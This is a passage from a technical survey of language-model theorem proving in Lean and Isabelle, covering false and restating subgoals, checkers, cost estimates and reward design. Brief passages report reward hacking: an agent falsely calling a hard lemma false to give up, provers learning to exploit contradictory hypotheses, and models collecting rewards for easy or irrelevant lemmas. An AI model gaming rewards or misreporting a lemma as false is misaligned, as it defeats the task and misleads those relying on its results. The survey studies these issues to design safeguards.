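lemma sub_back (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by sorry
lemma self_div (x : ℝ) : x / x = 1 := by sorry
lemma sum_pos (f : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ∀ n, 0 < f n) :
    0 < ∑' n, f n := by sorry
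lemma area_pos : 0 < ∫ x in Set.Ici (0 : ℝ), (1 : ℝ) := by sorry
```

- Subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3.
- Division by zero gives 0, so 0/0 is not 1.
- A divergent infinite sum gives 0. If every f(n) is 1, the third lemma states that 0 < 0.
- An integral that does not exist also gives 0. The last lemma integrates the constant 1 from 0 to infinity.

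Adding the hypotheses b ≤ a, x ≠ 0 and `Summable f`, respectively, repairs the first three. The fourth needs a different region or function, because no extra hypothesis would repair it.

The same errors affect benchmark theorems. Qiu and colleagues found four faulty statements among 40 number theory problems in ProverBench. One does not rule out a zero denominator. Another lists the possible remainders of a divisor but allows negative divisors, and −1 has none of the listed remainders. In the third, a product of six consecutive numbers is supposed never to be a fifth power, but the numbers can start from 0, which makes the product 0, a fifth power. The fourth states that a product leaves remainder 4 when divided by a prime p, although for p = 3 the product is 2. A false theorem has no sound proof sketch, so faulty benchmarks also produce false subgoals.

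### Disproving a subgoal in Lean

Lean can settle the question if someone finds a proof of the negation. For the first subgoal of the opening sketch, this is short:

```lean
lemma not_h1 : ¬ ∀ a b : ℝ, a^2 ≥ a*b := by
  intro h
  have h' := h 1 2
  norm_num at h'
```

To disprove the subgoal, a system must negate the whole statement, including the quantifiers over its variables, and prove that some a and b satisfy a² < ab. Inside the original proof, a and b are fixed but unknown, so Lean can prove neither a² ≥ ab nor a² < ab, because each holds for some values. A system that negates only the conclusion could use its compute on two unprovable statements. If the subgoal has hypotheses, the counterexample must satisfy them too.

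*Goedel-Architect* (2026) presents a system that plans a proof as a set of lemmas with their dependencies. When the prover proves the negation of a lemma, the system records the counterexample, a diagnosis and a suggested fix. It then edits that lemma and those that depend on it, and keeps the rest of the plan. Over sixteen rounds of revision on PutnamBench, the prover disproved one to four lemmas on each of 292 problems out of 672 (43%).

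*Maestro* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can claim that its target is false. The system then tries in parallel to prove the negation and to build a countermodel, a concrete example that satisfies every hypothesis but not the conclusion. The claim counts as unverified unless it has a Lean proof that compiles. This rule prevents the agent from giving up on a hard lemma by calling it false.

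*Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) tested disproof outside Lean, in TLA+, a language for specifying and verifying software systems. Its prover tried to prove the negation of every subgoal but caught no false ones that existing checks hadn't already rejected. The paper suggests that models may rarely propose trivially false subgoals, or that bad decompositions may already fail because their subgoals don't establish the parent claim. The second explanation can't cover every false subgoal, since the three at the start of this section do establish the theorem. The Putnam problems may just have given models more opportunities to make mistakes.

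Looking for a counterexample by trying particular values takes less computation. The inequality from the Putnam attempt fails on about 73% of its interval, so one random point would probably refute it. Random values are much less useful when a lemma concerns an unknown function or an infinite set. The test must also follow Lean's conventions. A Python test would not refute `sub_back` with 2 − 3 + 3, because Python gives 2, whereas the result in Lean's natural numbers is 3.

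### Asking a model whether a lemma is true

*Seed-Prover 1.5* uses a language model for this check when training its sketch-writing model. The language model is prompted for either an informal proof of the lemma or a counterexample. It may look up definitions in the sketch, but it must ignore the other lemmas, which "may be hallucinated or incorrect". This prevents one false lemma from being used as evidence for another, and it suits lemmas that state all their own hypotheses.

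The prompt also contains a list of junk values and an instruction to look for missing conditions on sums and integrals. The model should judge a statement incorrect if it holds in ordinary mathematics but fails in Lean because of a junk value. Two entries in the list don't match Mathlib. The list gives the logarithm of any negative number as 0, but Mathlib defines log x as log |x| for negative x, so log(−2) = log 2. The list also gives `encard`, a measure of a set's size, as 0 for infinite sets, but `Set.encard` gives infinity and a different function, `Set.ncard`, gives 0. A model that followed the list could approve a false lemma about logarithms, which the prover would then try and fail to prove.

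ByteDance's researchers report that informal disproof used fewer resources than disproof with a theorem prover, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible because "Take a = 1 and b = 2" is a complete refutation in words, while a formal one needs a correctly negated statement and a proof that compiles. The gap should be wider when the counterexample is a function whose properties also need proof.

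MechMath first uses Lean to check that a subgoal is well formed, then uses a general-purpose model to judge whether the subgoal matches the gap it came from and whether it can be true. If the extraction was faulty, the system extracts the subgoal again. If the subgoal itself is false, the system stops work on it and returns the diagnosis and the location of the gap to the model that wrote the proof, as it did with the inequality in the Putnam attempt. Hilbert keeps the part of the sketch above the false subgoal, and Varambally and colleagues' prompt also lets the model add subgoals for missing steps.

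Wischermann and colleagues tell their checker that a lemma is incorrect if it follows from an incorrect lemma. This rule is logically invalid, since the inequality at the start of this section is true even though it follows from three false subgoals. The rule may help to remove a line of reasoning that rests on a mistake, but it can also discard useful lemmas.

Models can also miss a false statement repeatedly. In the large Lean formalization of statistical learning theory that *AI4SLT* (2026) describes, three false statements survived several rounds of a model's own review. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on an integral, but the function was not monotone and could rise above the rectangle. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a human constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason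 to check the statement again. Three cases are too few to give an error rate, but they show that asking the same model to review a statement again may not help.

A wrong verdict from the checker can't make Lean accept an invalid proof. But the prover wastes attempts on any false lemma the checker approves, and the system may lose a sound sketch when the checker rejects a true lemma.

*Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge subgoals even earlier, while they are still in ordinary language. The model scores each decomposition for faithfulness, provability and suitability for Lean, and the system normally sends it on only if all three scores reach a threshold. If no decomposition does within the allowed rounds, the system sends on the best one.

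They chose this stage after an experiment on 184 undergraduate-level proofs. They gave Lean's error reports to one stage of the system at a time and allowed five rounds of correction. Revising the informal decomposition led to 94 complete Lean proofs, revising the formal statements to 83, and revising the proofs to 62. So the best way to fix an error that appears in a proof is often to revise an earlier stage. However, the task was to translate existing proofs, and a prover that has to find its own argument may fail for other reasons.

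### How many subgoals are false

MechMath provides the closest thing to a measured rate. These are the shares of subgoals that its checking model flagged as logically false or unprovable:

| Benchmark | Flagged for a logical error |
|---|---|
| Putnam 2025 | 1.22% |
| IMO 2025 | 1.49% |
| miniF2F | 1.23% |
| ProverBench | 7.05% |

These percentages may come from small counts. The Putnam rates for all types of error are consistent with a total of 164 subgoals, two of them with logical errors. The miniF2F figure equals 3 out of 244, which matches the count in the text of problems with logical errors, so this row may count problems instead of subgoals. The high rate for ProverBench could be partly due to its false theorems.

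Qiu and colleagues report no independent check of these flags, so the rates omit false subgoals that the model missed and may include true ones it rejected. MechMath's subgoals also come from Lean proofs based on informal solutions that a model had already checked, so sketches written from scratch could contain more errors.

The 43% from *Goedel-Architect* is the share of problems with at least one disproved lemma in sixteen rounds, not the share of lemmas that are false. The two results could be compatible, because if 1.5% of lemmas were false, independently of one another, a problem with 38 lemmas would have at least one false lemma about 44% of the time. The *Goedel-Architect* figure also omits any false lemma whose negation the prover failed to prove.

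None of the systems discussed here has a published, independently checked rate of false subgoals, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* does not report an error rate for its checking model. Researchers could measure both by sampling subgoals before any filtering, searching for a Lean proof or disproof of each, and comparing the results with the model's verdicts. Subgoals for which they found neither would remain uncertain, so each rate would be a range.

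### What a false subgoal costs

The earlier example of three lemmas, each with a proof rate of 0.1, needed about 30 attempts once the prover had a sound sketch. Suppose only a quarter of sketches are sound, and the prover makes 100 attempts on each bad one before giving up. On average, it will go through three bad sketches before it reaches a sound one, so it will make 300 attempts on bad sketches, about ten times as many as it needs to prove the lemmas in the sound one.

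In general, if a share s of sketches is sound and each bad one wastes C attempts, the expected waste is

C × (1 − s) / s.

With five subgoals per sketch, s = 1/4 would mean that each subgoal is true about 76% of the time, if they are independent. At MechMath's IMO rate of about 1.5% false subgoals, 93% of such sketches would be sound and about 8 attempts would be wasted. At its ProverBench rate, about 44 would be. The value of a check therefore depends heavily on the rate of false subgoals, which nobody has measured well.

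Suppose again that a quarter of sketches are sound, and that checking a sketch takes as much compute as one proof attempt. A checker that catches 90% of bad sketches and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones reduces the total from 330 attempts to about 68. Missing bad sketches adds far more proof attempts than rejecting good ones. If the checker misses half the bad sketches but accepts every good one, the total is 184. If it catches every bad sketch but rejects half the good ones, the total is 38, not counting the work of writing four more sketches on average.

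This makes a strict check sensible as long as new sketches take little compute to generate. *Seed-Prover 1.5* rejects a sketch if the model finds even one invalid lemma. A strict check helps less when good sketches are rare or the system limits how many it writes, because a wrong rejection may then discard the only sketch that would have worked.

### False premises in training data

Wasted attempts leave no trace in the training data, but a false subgoal can enter it as a premise of another statement. Take the opening sketch again and turn its subgoals into hypotheses:

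```lean
lemma sum_sq_given (a b c : ℝ) (h1 : a^2 ≥ a*b)
    (h2 : b^2 ≥ b*c) (h3 : c^2 ≥ c*a) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
  linarith
```

Lean accepts this proof, and the lemma is true, but for positive numbers it covers only the case a = b = c, where both sides are equal. Training on the proof would reinforce adding three inequalities but would teach a model nothing about proving the original theorem.

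If the false premise contradicts the other hypotheses, the statement becomes vacuous and any conclusion follows:

```lean
lemma anything (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hab : a < b)
    (h1 : a^2 ≥ a*b) : b = 1000 := by
  exfalso
  nlinarith [mul_pos ha (sub_pos.mpr hab)]
```

No numbers satisfy all three hypotheses. The command `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, which `nlinarith` then proves from the hypotheses. A prover that trains on many such examples could learn to look for conflicting hypotheses instead of proving the stated conclusion. No published experiment measures how often this happens or how much it hurts.

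*Algebraic World Model* (2026), which uses Lean to prove facts about games, tested for vacuous statements. Its tests included six theorems with unsatisfiable premises or an empty set of starting states. Lean's kernel can accept such theorems, but a separate audit of the statements flagged all six. One simple audit is to replace the conclusion with `False` and have the prover try to prove the result. If it succeeds, the hypotheses are contradictory. An automatic filter based on this test would also reject legitimate lemmas, because lemmas in a proof by contradiction have contradictory hypotheses.

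Requiring proofs of the premises is safer, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's cold start does this by using only complete proofs. The earlier curriculum has a higher risk of false premises, because some of its practice problems used earlier subgoals as premises. Unless a filter removes such problems, some of those subgoals can be false.

Seed-Prover's pool of proved lemmas also excludes false ones. ProofCompass, which trains no model, lets the prover assume earlier lemmas before they are proved. Its final proof includes only lemmas that the prover has proved, and Lean checks the result again. If a lemma's proof relied on a false premise, that premise is missing from the final file and Lean rejects the proof. Spark-Prover-X1 has no comparable safeguard for the unproved sketches in its pre-training data.

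## Subgoals that restate the goal or do no work

A subgoal can be true and faithful to the plan and still be no help. This sketch of the inequality has a single subgoal, which is the theorem multiplied by 2:

```lean
theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
  have h1 : 2*(a^2 + b^2 + c^2) ≥ 2*(a*b + b*c + c*a) := by sorry
  linarith
```

Lean accepts the sketch with its usual warning, because `linarith` only has to halve both sides. `h1` has no counterexample, so it passes every check from the previous section. But a proof of `h1` needs the same three squares as before, which don't appear in the sketch. `h1` is a restating subgoal, meaning it is true but about as hard to prove as the theorem.

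### Why logic cannot detect a restatement

An obvious test is whether the subgoal and the theorem are logically equivalent. It fails because any two provable statements are equivalent:

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) (hp : P) (hq : Q) : P ↔ Q :=
  ⟨fun _ => hq, fun _ => hp⟩
```

This proof of Q from P doesn't use P and repeats the existing proof of Q. In this sense the inequality is equivalent to the infinitude of primes, and to any provable subgoal proposed for it. A system that rejected subgoals for being equivalent to the goal would reject every provable one.

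Requiring a short derivation in both directions is a better test, but it still isn't good enough. The lemma `sq_diff` from the Seed-Prover section states that (x − y)² ≥ 0 for all x and y. The theorem follows from three instances of it in one line, and the lemma also follows from the theorem in one line:

```lean
example (h : ∀ a b c : ℝ, a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a)
    (x y : ℝ) : (x - y)^2 ≥ 0 := by
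  nlinarith [h x y y]
```

A prover can look up `sq_diff` in the library, but proving `h1` still requires the idea behind the proof. They differ in how many attempts a prover needs, so the test has to measure how hard each is for the prover that will attempt it.

### Counting attempts

*Seed-Prover 1.5* gives the criterion that the lemmas must be valid and the hardest one must be strictly easier than the original theorem. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Planning to Hammer* about Quarry, their system for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). If the prover cannot prove one of the lemmas, the whole decomposition fails, however easy the others are.

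Ignoring the work of writing the sketch, a split saves attempts only if the sum from the earlier calculation, 1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ, is smaller than 1/p, the expected number of attempts for the theorem itself. Suppose the theorem has a proof rate of 0.001, and a sketch splits it into two lemmas with a rate of 0.5 and one with a rate of 0.001. The lemmas need 2 + 2 + 1,000 = 1,004 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 for the theorem. The split makes the job slightly longer, although it looks like progress when the prover quickly proves two of the three lemmas.

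The total number of expected attempts is a stricter test than the difficulty of the hardest lemma. Three lemmas with a success rate of 0.002 each meet ByteDance's criterion because they are twice as easy as the theorem, but together they need 1,500 attempts, compared with 1,000 for the theorem. Splitting a theorem into three equally hard lemmas saves attempts only if each lemma's success rate is more than three times the theorem's. A sketch can also pass both tests and save few attempts. If the hard lemma in the first example had a rate of 0.0011 instead of 0.001, the total would be about 913 attempts, 9% fewer than the theorem needs.

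A single hard lemma is even more of a problem when the budget is small. If Seed-Prover 1.5's budget for each lemma amounts to nine tries, a lemma with a success rate of 0.001 per try has less than a 1% chance of being proved, so the system will almost always go on to split it.

### Padding, duplicates and unused lemmas

Restating subgoals often come with others that are useless for different reasons. This sketch has four subgoals, all of them true:

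```lean
theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
  have h1 : a^2 ≥ 0 := by sorry
  have h2 : 0 ≤ a^2 := by sorry
  have h3 : a^4 + b^4 + c^4 ≥ a*b*c*(a + b + c) := by sorry
  have h4 : 2*(a^2 + b^2 + c^2) ≥ 2*(a*b + b*c + c*a) := by sorry
  linarith
```

`h1` is a trivial fact that one tactic can prove, and `h2` is the same fact with the sides swapped. `h3` is an inequality harder than the theorem, since its usual proof applies the theorem twice. The assembly needs only `h4`, which restates the goal.

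Padding and duplicate subgoals take a proof attempt or two each. An unused lemma can take any number of attempts if the system has to prove every subgoal, and if the system can't prove it, it may abandon a sketch that would have worked without that lemma. A subgoal that restates the theorem takes as many attempts as the theorem itself.

Published proofs contain a lot of duplication. On the day DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came out, the mathematician Floris van Doorn quoted a dozen or so lines from the long 1992 IMO proof that Ren and colleagues had printed in their paper. Apart from a goal of `False`, the lines contain eleven `have` statements but only four different facts:

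- p = 2, three times
- q ≥ 3, three times
- r ≥ 4, three times
- pqr − 1 = 2(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1), twice

Each has a one-line proof. The last three copies are inside a nested block, where the proof could have used the originals. Van Doorn joked that the model had certainly learned to break proofs into small steps, but added that the proofs looked impressive and very different from those of some earlier models, which mostly found a couple of useful arguments for `nlinarith`. His example shows duplicated subgoals rather than a restated goal, and the copies only made the proof longer.

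Another Lean user, Deming Xu, posted a proof by the same model that does restate its goal. The theorem is that |x + 1/x| ≥ 2 for every nonzero real x. The model first proves the main step, (x + 1/x)² ≥ 4. It then states the theorem's conclusion as a subgoal, states it again inside the proof of that subgoal, and states it a third time inside that proof with the sides swapped. It uses the squared inequality only in the innermost proof. The restatements are harmless because the model has already proved the squared inequality. Without it, they would have left the whole problem unsolved. In a DeepSeek proof of the AM-GM inequality, the innermost step was `apply?`, a search command that had found nothing.

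### How restatement uses up the recursion

A recursive prover treats a subgoal that restates the goal like any other. It tries to prove the subgoal directly, fails for the same reason it failed on the theorem, and requests a sketch. If the new sketch restates the goal again, the process repeats until it reaches the depth limit.

With the default settings of Gödel's Poetry, 20 levels and 32 attempts at each statement, a chain of restatements produces 21 versions of one theorem and 672 attempts. These attempts may still find a proof. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, whichever version it targets, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%, the same as for 672 attempts at the original. The system has in effect raised k in pass@k, while also generating 20 sketches.

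Retries make this much worse. Hilbert allows five levels and four sketches per statement. If every sketch restated its goal and every direct attempt failed, it could attempt 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 versions of the theorem before stopping.

A case split can have the same effect. The system could split the inequality into the cases a ≥ b and a ≤ b, but neither assumption helps with the proof, so it would have to prove two statements that are each as hard as the theorem. After four levels of such splits, it would have 16 to prove.

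*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes recursive proof search for verified code in Lean and uses termination conditions to keep failed branches from consuming unlimited compute. But meeting one of these conditions doesn't show whether the theorem was too hard or the sketches only restated it. Restarting with the proved lemmas, as Seed-Prover 1.5 does, doesn't help if none of them helps prove the theorem, because the new search starts from the same problem with a longer prompt.

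### Comparing the text or the type

A program can check whether a subgoal repeats the theorem or another subgoal. MechMath's rule against identical subgoals is one such check, and would catch most of the duplicates Van Doorn quoted. Comparing Lean types instead of text also catches `h2`, because Lean treats 0 ≤ a² and a² ≥ 0 as the same statement. Neither comparison catches the factor of 2 in `h4`.

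The comparison has to include the hypotheses, or it will reject good lemmas. In the sample sketch that *Seed-Prover 1.5* prints for the 1999 Putnam problem, two of the five lemmas have exactly the same conclusion as the theorem. One assumes that the polynomial is zero, and the other assumes that it is a sum of two squares. These assumptions make both lemmas easy to prove. The last subgoal in Davis's sketch for the infinitude of primes is similar.

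### Deriving the theorem from one lemma

Another test is to keep one subgoal as a hypothesis, remove the others, and try to prove the theorem with a single tactic. If `linarith` succeeds with `h4` alone, `h4` is sufficient for the theorem and probably as hard to prove.

Existing tools could run this test with little extra work. *AXLE* (2026) describes a set of Lean utilities. One extracts each gap in a sketch as a standalone statement, and another tries to close a goal with a single tactic. In the paper's example, the tactic `grind` proves 2m + 1 − (2n + 1) = 2(m − n), which saves a call to a language model. The same tool could try to prove the theorem from each subgoal in turn.

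The test misses any restatement that takes more than one tactic to undo. It also misses the split of a = b into a ≥ b and a ≤ b, because neither inequality proves the theorem alone.

### Deleting what the proof doesn't use

To find unused lemmas, a system can delete one subgoal at a time and recompile. The assembly of the four-subgoal sketch still works without `h1`, `h2` and `h3`, but fails without `h4`. Reading the code is less reliable, because `linarith` draws on everything in the proof state and the code doesn't show which facts it used. The system has to recompile after every deletion because, when two subgoals are duplicates, the proof may need one of them but not both.

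This removes padding and unused lemmas before the prover attempts them, but it can't remove the subgoal that restates the goal, because the assembled proof depends on it.

ByteDance's judging prompt also penalizes unused lemmas by multiplying a sketch's score by the share of valid lemmas that the main proof uses. A sketch with a score of 9 that used two of its three valid lemmas would drop to 6. A sketch can avoid the penalty by calling a lemma it doesn't need, but the deletion test would detect this.

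### Comparing proof rates

The criterion is about proof rates, so the most direct test is to measure them. This works well when a lemma is much easier than the theorem. If the lemma has a proof rate of 0.1, 32 attempts will almost certainly produce a proof, giving the system both the proof and the measurement.

Comparing success rates works badly for the lemmas that matter most. If a theorem has a success rate of 0.001 per attempt, 32 attempts will usually produce no proof of it. The same is true of a lemma with a rate of 0.001 and of one with a rate of 0.005, so 32 attempts usually can't show which lemma is easier than the theorem. Getting even ten successes at a rate of 0.001 takes about 10,000 attempts, although the system needs only one success to have a proof.

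Zhang and colleagues decided against this test because it would take too long. Quarry's model proposes several decompositions for each goal, and an automated prover called CoqHammer tries to prove the lemmas, with up to 30 seconds for each. Testing five decompositions with four lemmas each could take ten minutes, which is Quarry's entire time budget for a theorem. Quarry instead predicts difficulty from features of the proof state, such as the complexity of a lemma's logical form and of the definitions in it. It ranks the decompositions by these predictions and starts with the most promising one.

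This takes very little time, and it should give `h4` about the same score as the theorem, since the two look almost alike. But Zhang and colleagues claim a link between these features and difficulty only for program verification, where much of the work is unfolding definitions. Contest problems can be short, use only elementary definitions and still be very hard. Quarry proved 7 to 13 percentage points more theorems than the strongest competing system on three benchmarks, but that margin is the combined effect of planning and ranking.

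### Asking a model to judge the sketch

A language model can recognize a restatement that no fixed rule covers. ByteDance's prompt rejects a sketch outright if any lemma is circular or trivial, or if the sketch leaves its main argument to another lemma, as this one does:

```lean
lemma sq_ab (a b : ℝ) : (a - b)^2 ≥ 0 := by sorry

lemma main_step (a b c : ℝ) (h : (a - b)^2 ≥ 0) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by sorry

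theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a :=
  main_step a b c (sq_ab a b)
```

The extra hypothesis in `main_step` makes it look like a smaller problem, but any prover already has that fact available. The prompt's term for this is "proof by delegation". Under its instructions, the judge must reject every such lemma because the reasoning that combines the parts is hidden behind a `sorry`. That rule would also exclude Davis's sketch for the infinitude of primes, where the remaining step is easy.

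Under the prompt, a fact that `ring` can prove counts as trivial, but a lemma with a short proof from a powerful library theorem does not, because naming a key fact can be useful. Lemmas that pass these checks but are as hard as the original theorem get the lowest score for value.

A judge's main weakness is that it has to predict how hard a lemma will be for a different model to prove. It may approve a lemma that looks easy in informal mathematics but is awkward to prove in Lean.

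### Declining to split in Maestro

In Maestro, one language model, the coordinator, sees the whole proof and decides what the others do next. When the provers fail on a statement, a planner proposes a decomposition in ordinary language, and a judge reviews it before it is translated into Lean. According to *Maestro*, the judge mainly checks whether the plan divides the difficulty. It compares the hardest remaining part with the original goal, discounting routine rewriting, and sends the plan back if it only adds easy lemmas around one that is as hard as the original goal. After at most six rounds, the system may go ahead with a rejected plan as an experiment.

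The planner can also report that splitting won't help, but difficulty alone isn't a sufficient reason. It must show that several substantially different decompositions all lead back to the same hard subproblem, and name the earlier choice in the proof that caused it. If the judge independently agrees, the statement goes back to the coordinator, which can change the plan at a higher level. Most recursive provers lack this option and always respond to failure by splitting again.

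*Maestro* compares a plain coding agent, a decompose-and-judge system, and the full system on the 100 problems of FATE-X to separate the effect of splitting from that of coordination. The decompose-and-judge system checks that every lemma is easier than its parent and splits a lemma again whenever the prover fails to prove it, but has no coordinator.

| Model | Plain agent | Decompose and judge | Maestro |
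|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 77 | 76 | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 72 | 84 |

Instructing a judge to accept only easier lemmas did not make splitting worthwhile here. The plain agent can write its own lemmas, which may be why extra splitting added so little. Differences of one or two problems are also within normal variation between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's plain agent averaged only 66 over three runs, so decomposition may have helped that model a little.

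The experiment doesn't show how much the judge contributes, because it doesn't include a version that splits without a judge. It doesn't show the value of declining to split either, because the full system also has detailed failure reports, models that look for new approaches, and the ability to discard part of a proof.

That freedom determined the outcome on one problem, which asks for a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem. The decompose-and-judge system chose an unsuitable curve early on and kept splitting the lemmas that depended on it. Maestro also started with a curve that didn't work, but its coordinator traced two failing lemmas back to the curve and dropped 22 lemmas, including 19 that were already proved but had brought the theorem no closer to a proof. Maestro completed the proof 1.4 hours later.

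### Judging the plan without splitting in Lean Graph Search

*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge in a system that never splits the theorem into lemmas. The prover instead writes one complete proof and revises it up to 31 times using Lean's error messages. The paper's main contribution is a search engine that follows the dependencies between Mathlib theorems.

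In standard mode, the prover starts without any search results. In reasoning mode, a model first writes a plan and searches for theorems to support it. It is prompted to start with powerful library theorems that might give the conclusion almost directly, which would make most of the steps unnecessary. A judge then assesses whether the plan's steps would be manageable as Lean subgoals, with instructions to consider how hard they are to write in Lean, not their mathematical elegance. The system develops two plans in parallel and revises each up to three times. If the judge accepts neither, the prover receives the theorems found for both.

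Xu and colleagues also tested a memory of failed attempts. When the same error occurs twice with the same unsolved goals, the next prompt marks that approach as a dead end. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Benchmark | Problems | Standard | Reasoning | Standard, with memory | Reasoning, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-H | 100 | 71 | 75 | 73 | 81 |
| MathlibMPR-Prop | 50 | 41 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
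| Lean-IMO-Bench, basic | 30 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench, advanced | 30 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| All | 210 | 143 | 143 | 142 | 151 |

Planning ahead gives no overall gain without the memory, but with it, reasoning mode solves nine more problems, eight of them on FATE-H. On FATE-H, reasoning mode costs 1.22 times as much as running without search, compared with 1.01 times for standard mode. Each setting had only one run per problem, and reasoning mode adds a plan, an early search and a judge together, so the results don't isolate the effect of judging the plan.

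### When a restatement helps

Reformulating a goal as an equivalent or stronger statement can make it much easier to prove. Take the theorem that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < 2 for every positive integer n. Direct induction fails because knowing only that the sum up to n is below 2 doesn't show that it stays below 2 after the next term is added. Induction does prove the stronger claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n, because the next term, 1/(n + 1)², is less than 1/n − 1/(n + 1). The theorem follows from this claim in one line, so the single-lemma test would flag the claim even though it is the best subgoal available. The proof about prime factors that MechMath had to rewrite needed the same kind of change.

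*Maestro* instructs its judge not to treat logical equivalence alone as decisive, because an equivalent but stronger statement may be the right one for induction.

A subgoal can be useful even if it only changes the form of a statement. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which describes language-model agents for proofs about real-time scheduling, recommends such subgoals and calls them reshaping subgoals. For example, if the proof state includes the statement that at most one element of a list remains after filtering by a condition, a subgoal can restate this as a bound on the count of elements that meet the condition. The two statements are equivalent, but a library lemma about counting applies only to the second.

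Quarry's main example also starts with a restatement. The theorem is that removing a certain vertex from a graph leaves its maximum degree equal to n. Quarry replaces the equation with two inequalities, at most n and at least n, which together are equivalent to it. Each inequality can then be proved separately, and Quarry proved the theorem with a tree of 12 statements. GPT-5.2 had started all eight of its attempts at a complete proof the same way, but could not fill in the details in a single pass.

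Even multiplying the inequality by 2 might help. The difference between the two sides of `h1` is (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)², without the factor of one half, which a model may recognize more easily. A system can allow for this by making the usual attempts to prove a suspected restatement directly, but splitting it again only if the new sketch introduces a different idea.

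## Rewards that teach a model to decompose

The checks in the last two sections filter out bad sketches after a model has written them, but they can also be used as rewards to train the model to write better ones. The simplest reward is 1 if a sketch leads to a complete proof that Lean accepts and 0 otherwise, but this measures the quality of the sketch itself poorly.

### Good sketches that fail and bad ones that succeed

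Suppose a prover makes four attempts at each lemma, and a sketch gets a reward of 1 if all its lemmas are proved and 0 otherwise. A good sketch splits a hard theorem, which the prover proves in 0.1% of attempts, into three lemmas that it proves in 10% of attempts each. Within four attempts, the prover proves a given lemma about 34% of the time and all three about 4% of the time, so the good sketch gets a reward of 0 about 96% of the time. A useless sketch of an easy theorem, with a single lemma that restates the theorem, gets a reward of 1 about 94% of the time if the prover proves the theorem in half of its attempts.

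GRPO compares attempts at the same theorem, so sketches of an easy theorem don't gain an advantage over sketches of a hard one. But the rewards within a group often differ too little for the comparison to be useful. If a group contains eight sketches of the hard theorem, each as good as the one above, there is about a 72% chance that all eight fail. On the easy theorem, a sensible split into three lemmas, each with a rate of 0.8, succeeds 99.5% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from the restatement's 94%.

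A reward of 0 also doesn't show which part was at fault. It counts as much against a sound assembly and the proved lemmas as against the lemma that the prover didn't prove. This is the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning. More attempts at each lemma would reduce the problem, but grading a single sketch could then take nearly a hundred proof attempts.

### Rewarding lemmas when the theorem fails

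One remedy is to reward each part separately. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, did this in Isabelle with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model can state a lemma mid-proof, use it immediately and prove it afterwards as a separate task. It can propose further lemmas while proving that one, so a complete proof forms a tree with the theorem at the root.

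A proof in the tree is locally correct if Isabelle accepts it assuming the lemmas it proposes, much as Lean checks an assembly while the subgoals are still `sorry`. It is globally correct if the model has proved those lemmas too. Every globally correct proof gets a reward of 1, even if the model fails to prove the theorem at the root. If the theorem depends on L₁ and L₂ and the model proves only L₂, the theorem's proof gets 0 and L₂'s proof gets 1.

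These rewards train a second model, the value function V, to predict how likely the prover is to prove a given statement. The prover then trains on each locally correct proof with the weight

w = γʰ × V(L₁) × … × V(Lₖ),

where L₁, …, Lₖ are the lemmas it proposes, h is its length and γ is e^(−0.0005), slightly less than 1. Proofs that are not locally correct have a weight of 0.

This formula gives partial credit to a sketch whose lemmas the prover failed to prove. Suppose V is 0.5 for L₁ and 0.9 for L₂, and the theorem's proof has length 500. The proof's weight is then 0.78 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.35, even though L₁ is still unproved. Expert iteration would not use this proof, because it trains only on complete ones.

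A model could collect rewards by proposing short, easy lemmas, so Dong and his coauthors added two filters. The first discards a proof if one of its lemmas directly implies the theorem. It is meant to catch lemmas that restate the goal, but it may also discard a proof that uses a helpful stronger claim, such as the one for induction in the previous section. The second removes a lemma if the proof still works without it. This filter applies only when the theorem's proof is locally correct, because otherwise there is no working proof to test.

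In one example from Dong and colleagues, the model was trying to prove that the shortest path from a vertex to itself has length 0. It proposed a lemma that the shortest path between two vertices is no longer than any other path between them. The model proved the lemma, which passed both filters, and trained on it even though the proof of the theorem itself contained mistakes. Dong and colleagues also found lemmas that only rephrased ones already in the training data, and they note that the proposed lemmas rarely involved complex ideas.

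So the model was also rewarded for lemmas that didn't help prove the theorem. The paper doesn't report whether such lemmas became more common during training, so we don't know whether the model learned to exploit this. These lemmas may still have been useful, since proving a rephrased or unrelated lemma gives the model practice. Of the lemmas proved during training, 37.7% were not in the dataset, though some of these may be rephrasings.

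### What the lemma rewards achieved

Dong and colleagues tested the model on theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a library of Isabelle formalizations. They removed the lemmas that humans had written to help prove each theorem, so the model had to invent its own. In a preliminary test with four attempts per theorem, removing the lemmas lowered one model's score from 39.7% to 35.7%.

The table compares models that could and couldn't propose lemmas, before and after reinforcement learning. Each model had 16 attempts per theorem on the AFP sets and 64 on miniF2F.

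| Model and training | AFP test | AFP 2023 | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lemmas, supervised | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
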